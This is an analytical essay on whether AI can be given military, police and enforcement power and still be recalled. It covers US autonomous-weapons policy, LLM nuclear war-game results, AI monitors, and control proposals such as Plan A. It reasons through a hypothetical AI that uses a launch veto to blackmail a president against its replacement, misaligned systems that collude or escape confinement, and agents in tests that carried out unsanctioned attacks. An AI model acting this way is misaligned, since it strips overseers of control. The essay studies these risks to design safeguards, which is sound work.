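No state has bought a force like that yet. In Ukraine, a typical strike by one small drone still takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. They include a pilot, an operator who watches the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. AI systems act alone more often where the most they can do at one time is block a payment or stop a computer command.

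### What do US rules allow?

The United States doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Its main rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. With some exceptions, senior officials must also review such weapons before development starts and again before troops use them.

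A commander might meet this standard by approving every shot, or by deciding once to send a drone into an area where it will choose its own targets. The reviews could make the rule stricter than it sounds, but DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons go through them.

President Trump ordered an update in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue it and required a review every year. In July the update was still pending, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that even the term "autonomous weapons" had no settled meaning. The memorandum directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster but to make sure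 it is controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. This requirement roughly covers noticing a fault and enforcing a recall, but not whether people could agree to act or whether they could fight without the system.

In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. A chapter about the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon says that its AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own today.

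Pentagon funding suggests that AI systems could gain more enforcement power fairly soon. The Pentagon's group for autonomous warfare started in late 2025 with $225 million, and CSIS reports a request of roughly $54 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It remains a concept, with a plan due by October 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, but the Army wants to speed up work on autonomous artillery and combat vehicles to get them to troops by fiscal year 2028. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had set deadlines for the next steps.

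The requirement for human judgement is currently Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would make it law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### Which weapons choose their own targets?

For decades, crews have been able to set some ships' guns and air defence batteries to fire automatically at incoming missiles, because they may have only seconds to react. A person still switches the automatic mode on and can switch it off.

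CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Most of these drones need a radio link to a pilot, which jamming can break, so both armies have a strong reason to let the drone finish an attack alone. Software that recognises targets or helps a drone navigate is already routine. CSIS contradicts itself on full autonomy, claiming first that nobody has fielded a drone that can handle a whole mission, with Russia's V2U coming closest, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' view that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. Such weapons probably exist, but in small numbers.

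The software that draws up target lists may matter more than the drones. In 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, whom officers could then approve as targets. Such an officer is like a minister choosing among three policies that an AI system put in her briefing. CSIS wants the US definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. A House committee has made a similar proposal, to extend the US directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

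### May an AI company refuse?

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed whether a company may limit how the armed forces use its model. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced models weren't reliable enough to run them. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute appears to have been about what the Pentagon might do later.

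In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a national security risk to the Pentagon's supply chain under two separate laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views and blocked a government-wide ban on its products. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

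The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could train its contract terms into the model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and hadn't meant it for a US company that openly built safety limits into its products, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The June memorandum applies more widely, ordering agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval.

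The Pentagon's concern is legitimate. A weapon that stops working in battle can get people killed, and voters didn't choose Anthropic's managers. But a model that might refuse an order also creates some of the same risk for a coup leader as a soldier who might refuse. If a model will carry out any lawful order, somebody has to decide what is lawful, and during a coup the leader would claim that right. Even so, a company's refusal is weak protection, because the company can change its terms and the government can buy a different model.

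### Nuclear weapons and simulated crises

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not provide for inspections, and it covers only the decision itself, not how much AI may shape the warnings and options a president sees before deciding.

In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested what language models do when they make such decisions themselves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

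In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never gave in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

These games can't show how often a real AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. There were only 21 of them, no lives were at stake, and a model may treat such a scenario as a game to be won. The effect of the deadline is more worrying than the 95%, because it suggests that a model could seem cautious in unhurried tests but behave differently in a crisis, when people would have the least time to check its advice.

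### The UN talks

Governments have agreed on less for other weapons. A week of UN talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to begin by the end of the year. The conference's 128 countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Russia did so, according to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026), and activists also blamed the United States.

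Even allies describe the goal of human oversight differently. The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" with the British "meaningful human control". Until at least 2028, each country will probably decide for itself what its phrase allows.

### Police and regulators

Police mostly use AI for recommendations. In London, cameras compare faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people, and an officer decides whether to stop anyone. The US Department of Homeland Security, which runs the border and immigration agencies, forbids staff to rely solely on AI for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or refusals of benefits. However, a revised directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including these bans, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The chief AI officer must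 record the reasons, and the waiver must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy.

Fines are closer to full automation. In New South Wales, AI searches roadside photographs for drivers holding phones, but a person checks each suspected offence before the driver receives a fine. Detecting speeding requires less judgement because the camera measures the speed and reads the number plate. A speeding fine can go out without human review, and a person may get involved only if the driver objects.

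Software has the most freedom to act alone when it blocks or pauses something. A bank's fraud detection system can stop a card payment before anyone at the bank knows about it. US stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. The exchanges use a simple rule for this, not AI, and the halt ends without anyone having to override the software.

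### Inside AI companies

AI companies use AI to monitor their users and their other AI systems, since no staff could read millions of conversations. Some of these monitors can act before any person knows something is wrong. A filter might stop an answer halfway through because it appears to help with making a biological weapon. Other monitors inspect commands before an AI agent runs them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an optional mode in which a model approves or blocks risky commands instead of the user. When the model blocks a command, the agent has to try something else, and if this keeps happening, the tool prompts the user.

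Many monitors only read records of what agents have done and report suspicious cases to staff, who decide whether to close an account or stop a project. This can be slow. When agents in AISI's tests carried out unsanctioned attacks, three days passed before security monitoring detected the problem and staff stopped the runs.

A monitor that can block only an agent's commands has little power over people. It would have much more if engineers did all their work through such agents, because it could then block a command to remove it.

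### Is human approval more than a formality?

The table places examples from each setting on a scale from advice to action without approval.

| Setting | Advice | Action with human approval | Action without prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Target lists and battle plans | Drones that finish an attack on a target the pilot chose | Air defences in automatic mode, and probably a few drones |
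| Police and regulators | Possible matches from face recognition | Fines for using a phone at the wheel in New South Wales | Trading halts and some speeding fines |
| AI companies | Alerts to staff | Agents that ask before running a command | Filters and monitors that block commands |

Most decisions to kill or detain someone still fall in the first two columns. The protection this gives depends on what people do before approving a decision.

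The people who review an AI system's suggestions sometimes check very little. Sources told *+972* that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by the AI system Lavender, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the officers knew that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine every target independently.

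People sometimes fail to check an AI system's output even when they have time. In 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after software matched his old licence photograph to a blurred image of the thief. The report on the match warned that it was only a lead, not grounds for an arrest. After the match, the police had months to check where Williams had been, but they relied on a weak identification by someone who hadn't seen the theft.

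The Pentagon's oversight of its AI projects looks weak. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects in 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them said their project's requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, and people can't correct a system that nobody monitors. The office that teaches staff about these principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects can't represent all 300, and some were at an early stage.

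It is hard to tell from an approval rate alone how carefully people review an AI system's proposals. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its requests for permission. They may have been clicking out of habit, or most of the requests may have been harmless. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 80 of the wrong ones and approves the other 20. A bored reviewer rejects 80 proposals at random, catching about 8 wrong ones and approving the other 92. Both reviewers approve 92% of the proposals. To tell them apart, somebody has to know which proposals were wrong, for example by planting a few wrong ones.

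Human judgement worked in at least one famous case. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launch.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that Congress require a minimum decision window before an autonomous weapon kills. This would have helped with Lavender, if the reports are right, but it would be dangerous in air defence, where a missile could land before the window closed. More time also helps only if people have other evidence to check, as Petrov did with his radar. An officer who has an hour but sees only the evidence the AI system selected may still approve the same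 target.

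## Can enforcement be handed over and still be taken back?

Two plans put the handover of enforcement at opposite ends of the sequence. In a 2012 paper, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny", which would take over surveillance and enforcement first so that people could prepare safely for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, would have AI systems do years of research before anyone let them control weapons.

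### The nanny and Plan A

Goertzel's nanny would be more intelligent than people, but not vastly so. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and command a large force of robots. It would stop people from building technologies that threatened its mission, and it would help end disease and scarcity. Goertzel wanted it to be very reluctant to change its own goals, to quickly make itself smarter, or to do anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to give up control of the world within 200 years.

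This order is attractive because it deals with outside risk at once. A nanny could stop an AI race in every country, giving people as long as they needed for alignment research. But they would have to trust the nanny before doing that research. A system that can safely hold the world's weapons for two centuries may not be much easier to build than the superintelligence it is meant to delay. The duty to step down is also weaker than it sounds, because the nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI rather than back to people.

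*AI 2040* recommends a plan but doesn't predict that anyone will follow it. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't listed as an author, describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the early 2030s, companies train more capable AI in data centres that both countries inspect, and the two governments jointly raise the limit on its capability. In the middle of the decade, they pause at about the level of the best human minds.

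The plan relies mainly on confining these systems and doesn't assume that they are trustworthy when they start work on alignment. The data centres' connections are so slow that stealing a model over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the researchers' systems do and report suspicious behaviour to people.

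Around 2040, if people are very certain that the systems are fully aligned, they would hand AI what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer". The US president and China's leader would still make day-to-day decisions, but if somebody attempted a coup and tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse.

### Why give up the last levers at all?

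People who had managed AI safely until 2039 might prefer to keep their weapons. Plan A proposes handing enforcement over because agreements between governments tend to break down. Alexander mentions the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before collapsing, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A reply posted under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026) cites the team's own modelling to put the chance that the deal with China dissolves or seriously weakens by 2040 at about 50%. If the deal had an even chance of surviving each decade, it would have only a one-in-eight chance of surviving three.

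A hidden AI project could also catch up if the pause lasted long enough, and a leader could start a nuclear war at any time. Once aligned AI exists, these dangers come mostly from people, so the authors would rather give an aligned system the final say over them.

It's unclear how much the sovereignty layer includes. If AI controls only the missiles, a general can still take the capital with tanks. If it controls the tanks and the police as well, people run the policy layer only because the AI lets them. Alexander accepts this, since he gives the systems' alignment as the reason people would keep control of policy. *Pause at least after unipolarity* draws a similar line. Its author hopes that a coalition with something like a worldwide monopoly on violence would respect countries' sovereignty, except on military matters and the building of more powerful AI. These exceptions are big, since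 they could cover any law on who may inspect or replace the AI enforcer.

AI would affect policy well before 2040 in any case. Alexander describes an ecosystem of AI forecasters that help voters and politicians decide what to support. Before voting on whether to give AI control of the missiles, many people would presumably ask an AI for advice.

Some readers doubt that people would still have a choice by then. One told the team that millions of systems as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would escape control regardless of regulation. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, someone conceded in a reply that if confinement can't hold systems as capable as top experts, people would have to pause at a lower level where it can.

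According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the plan's epilogue turns the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI into permanent property rights over resources in space. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* explores how AI enforcers aboard spacecraft could uphold such rights. Nobody on Earth could recall an enforcer that had left for another star, so a mistake in 2040 could last a very long time. Mowshowitz writes that the plan's authors would prefer a slower handoff than the one in their scenario.

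The nanny would step down in favour of another AI, and Plan A depends on alignment having succeeded. People who handed over some enforcement would need other safeguards to be able to take it back from a system that resisted.

### An AI that may only block a launch

A veto is the least power an AI would need to stop Alexander's coup leader. Missile crews would fire only if the president gave the order and the AI consented, and the AI could never order a launch itself. The United States has used coded locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use, and an AI veto would add a judgement about whether to allow the launch.

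A veto gives the AI no weapon it could use to resist dismissal, so people can still enforce a recall. The crews still operate the missiles and keep their skills. But a veto doesn't help people notice a fault. The AI might go decades without receiving an order it should block, and during that time a scheming system would look exactly like a faithful one.

It could also use the veto for blackmail. A country's missiles deter a rival only if the rival expects the country to fire back. Suppose that the AI privately tells the president it will block any retaliation unless she gives it more computing power and cancels its planned replacement. She can have engineers remove the veto, but this takes *d* days, and the country has no reliable deterrent in the meantime. If that adds a risk *r* of an attack each day, and an attack would cost *W*, the expected cost of refusing the AI's demand is about

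*d* × *r* × *W*.

The table uses invented numbers, with the cost of an attack set at $100 trillion.

| Extra risk of attack without a deterrent | Removing the veto takes 10 days | Removing the veto takes 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Calm period: 1 in 100,000 per day | $10 billion | About $40 million |
| Crisis: 1 in 100 per day | $10 trillion | About $40 billion |

The AI can demand a thousand times as much in a crisis as in a calm period, so it would do best to wait for a crisis. The president shouldn't treat the figures as fair terms, though, because the AI could make another demand the next day. If she could never remove the veto, the AI could keep making demands for as long as the country relied on those missiles.

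The AI could also offer to block retaliation against the rival, which would make a surprise attack much safer, and ask to run on the rival's computers in return. It could start a war this way even if it had no power to launch weapons. If it held vetoes in both countries, it could choose which one to leave unable to retaliate.

A quick override would weaken these threats, but if the president could use it alone, the veto wouldn't restrain her in a coup. The override could instead require the agreement of, say, the leaders of the legislature and a senior judge, who would all need deputies in case an attack killed them. Alternatively, each veto could lapse after a day. Missile submarines are hard to find, so a country that has them could still retaliate the next day. The AI could delay a rash launch while other people intervened, but it could sell the rival only a day's delay. A country that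 kept all its missiles on land might lose them in that day, so a one-day veto would suit it much less well.

### Several AIs that must agree

A country could divide the veto among AI systems from different developers. One system might alert people to a fault in another, and the loyal systems could help people enforce a recall.

The risk of wrongly blocking a legitimate order depends on how many systems must agree to block it. Suppose there are three systems, each with a 5% chance of making this mistake. If any one of them can block a launch, the chance of a wrongful block is about 14%. If two must agree, the chance falls to about 0.7%. Both figures assume that the systems' mistakes are independent. If all three always make the same mistakes together, the chance is 5% under either rule, and the country gains nothing by having three.

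The strongest objection is that the systems could collude. In the AI-takeover ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to keep the peace between the two countries but serves the aims of the two misaligned systems that built it. People on both sides accept it because they expect the two systems, as rivals, to check each other. A reader praised a later AI Futures Project scenario, in which several American companies' systems compete, for identifying the pressure on misaligned systems to cooperate.

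A commenter on Mowshowitz's post who defended mutual monitoring doubted that any single trick could break the defences of every developer's models. But he accepted that if a data centre held many misaligned systems and no aligned ones, they could all collude. Using models from different developers therefore helps only if at least one developer has aligned its models, or if the systems have a reason to betray one another.

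People could give AI systems a reason to expose plots by offering a reward. Plotters would then take a risk by including any system that expected to receive it. Under Plan A, people prepare to trade with AI systems that escape or make progress towards escaping, and don't treat them purely as enemies. A reader complained that this seemed to reward misaligned systems but not aligned ones, and the reply was that the AI Futures Project would want to reward both. Rewards work best while people still control the computers, money and weapons, because systems that already held most of the force could offer each other more than people could.

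### AIs that refuse unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed another restraint in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen" that would be loyal to the people they work for and willing to break the law for them. They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break the law, particularly agents that exercise government power.

This would mainly protect a recall from a human leader who wanted to prevent it. In South Korea in 2024, President Yoon's martial law decree banned the National Assembly's activities, but the constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. AI soldiers that obeyed the latest decree would have kept the legislators out, while soldiers that put the constitution first would have let them in to vote. The law can help people agree to act by settling in advance who may decide, and a law-following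 force could then help them enforce the decision.

However, a leader can often make an order lawful by declaring an emergency, replacing judges, or persuading a friendly legislature to pass a new law. If the AI accepts whatever the current authorities say, it may help him take power one legal step at a time. If it relies on its own reading of the constitution, it both decides what the law means and has the force to impose that decision. A state could reduce this problem by giving the AI a few fixed duties, such as never keeping elected legislators out of their building, but nobody could write down every case beforehand.

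It also offers little protection against the AI itself. A scheming system would obey the law only until it was strong enough to disobey, and an honest system might still mistake a lawful shutdown order for an unlawful one.

### A legal procedure for resuming control

A law could deal with that last problem by naming who may order a recall, what evidence they need and who will take over the work. It could also require the AI to obey a recall order even if it considers the order mistaken. Such a law would address agreement, the condition that the other safeguards mostly neglect. Without it, officials who suspected the AI would have to argue about who was in charge while the AI still commanded the police.

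It is hard to choose how many people must agree to a recall. If one minister could order it, a plotter would need to win over only that minister to disarm the state, but if it took a large majority, the AI's supporters could block it. A cautious procedure can also go unused. The US Constitution's 25th Amendment, adopted in 1967, lets the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet suspend a president they consider unable to do the job, but if the president objects, they need two-thirds of both houses of Congress to keep him out. Nobody used this power in the amendment's first 50 years.

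A procedure also does nothing to enforce its own result, so people would need another safeguard to back it up.

### An expiry date

People could make the AI's authority end on a fixed date unless they renewed it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. A time limit makes agreement easier because the AI's supporters have to win a vote to extend it, as with AI-drafted laws that lapse unless legislators renew them.

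An armed force can ignore its expiry date unless somebody can make it leave. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for no more than six months, and for centuries they gave up their powers. Then Sulla marched on Rome with his army and took the office without a time limit. He resigned voluntarily, but Julius Caesar, who also commanded legions, became dictator for life. The nanny's 200-year limit has the same weakness, and by the time it expired, nobody alive would remember how to govern without the nanny.

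A set end date also gives a scheming system a reason to act before then, if it expects people to dismiss it on that date.

An expiry date works better if the machinery stops by itself. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that, under Plan A, software on the chips would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips at any time. American chips would run only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. Each message works as a very short renewal. The AI can't extend its own authority as long as somebody else controls the messages and it has no chips that run without them. The people who control the messages still have to notice that something is wrong, or they will keep renewing out of habit.

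### Human forces kept in being

A state could also keep enough human soldiers and police to defeat its AI forces. They could enforce a recall and would still have the skills to do the work afterwards. This safeguard doesn't depend on the AI's honesty or on how anyone interprets the law.

The cost rises as AI forces improve. Suppose the human force starts out four times as strong as the AI force, and the AI force doubles in strength every two years. If each side's chance of winning again equals its share of the total strength, people's chance would fall from 80% at the start to 50% after four years and 20% after eight. To keep their original advantage over those eight years, they would have to make their own force 16 times as strong. If they didn't, a finance minister would probably question the expense of keeping an obsolete army alongside the AI force.

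Limiting the AI force instead would be cheaper. People could cap the number of armed machines, or have human soldiers guard the fuel and ammunition depots and issue only a few days' supply at a time. A small human force can then matter more than its size suggests. But a rival that accepted no such limits would gain a military advantage, so a country might need a treaty to keep the limits in place. Human soldiers could also launch a coup, one of the dangers that made an AI veto attractive.

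### Destroying the computers

Plan A's most drastic safeguard, which it calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, is to place each country's AI where its rival can destroy it. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's forces, and China would build its own in Canada. If China found that the United States had broken the agreement, it would stop sending the "continue" messages and destroy the American data centres. The United States could do the same to China.

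This safeguard mainly secures enforcement, since an AI system can't resist for long without computers to run on. It also helps with agreement, because a government that has come to depend on its AI might never agree to shut it down, but a rival doesn't need that government's consent. However, the safeguard makes it harder to manage without the AI, because destroying the computers would remove trustworthy systems along with bad ones.

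In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson criticises the arrangement. The plan pauses improvements in AI software from about 2030 but lets the world's computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. That extra power is the dry tinder. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. On that estimate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast as without the build-up. In 2040 it would be roughly 600 times as fast, and a process that would have taken a year could take less than a day.

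The threat of mutual destruction is meant to deter cheating, but Davidson doubts it would. The other side would have to detect a violation within days at most, even though the cheating side could have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the inspections. It would also have to destroy the cheating side's data centres before that side could fly in troops to defend them or copy the most valuable software elsewhere. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres.

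He is most concerned that leaders would decide not to attack. In nuclear deterrence, a country holds back because its enemy would strike in return. China would likewise leave America's data centres alone because the United States would destroy China's in response. To keep the cheat from rebuilding quickly, each side would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

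China would also fall further behind. In the plan's projection for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Both also keep older chips in storage, where they would survive the destruction, and the United States has ten times as many as China. Carrying out the threat would therefore take China from more than half as much computing power as the United States to a tenth as much. A Chinese leader would do it only if he remained convinced that an intelligence explosion was too dangerous for anyone to attempt.

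More countries would complicate this further. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of China but not of the United States, so the United States would have to trust China to destroy them. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes that every participating nation should have significant power to monitor and halt dangerous AI worldwide. That would reduce the need to trust one rival but increase the chance of a mistaken halt. If ten countries could each halt everyone's AI, and each had a 1% chance per year of doing so wrongly, a wrongful halt would happen in nearly one year out of ten.

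Davidson had raised the dry tinder problem when he commented on a draft of the plan, and mutual destruction is central to the plan partly for that reason. In a supplement, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, says the case for building more data centres holds only if inspections and destruction are reliable. That case also depends on hidden projects being a serious danger, since a long pause would give them time to catch up.

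In a reply in the discussion of the plan, the team also argues that it is better for progress under a deal to come mostly from more computing power than from better software. People can reverse that progress by destroying chips, whereas they can't make researchers forget a discovery. When a reader suggested dismantling the chip industry instead, the AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would give a hidden project with 100,000 chips a much bigger advantage over everyone else.

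Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start by improving software slowly and restricting the number of chips, because this keeps more options open. If software turned out to be the more dangerous route, people could still build more chips. Giving up data centres would be very hard once the world was full of them, even if it became clear that they couldn't be destroyed reliably in an emergency. This is a good argument against relying on mutual destruction before anyone has shown that it would work. However, discoveries in software would also be hard to reverse, and Davidson acknowledges that they are more likely to leak to hidden projects.

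He also suggests that, as the stock of chips grows, people could make the threat believable by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. A leader's loss of nerve could then no longer prevent the strike. But this would hand AI one of the most destructive kinds of enforcement during the 2030s, years before Plan A expects anyone to have established that AI is aligned. A system that could destroy most of the economy could also extract far more by threatening to do so than one that could only block a missile launch.

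Governments could automate less than this. Chips that stop when the messages stop don't need an AI to decide, and a false alarm would interrupt some work rather than ruin an industry. People could still decide whether to bomb if the chips kept running. That might be too slow against a cheat who had secretly disabled the locks, which is why Davidson's suggestion is tempting. But that suggestion has the same problem as Goertzel's nanny, because people would need an AI they could trust with enforcement before finishing the research meant to produce one.
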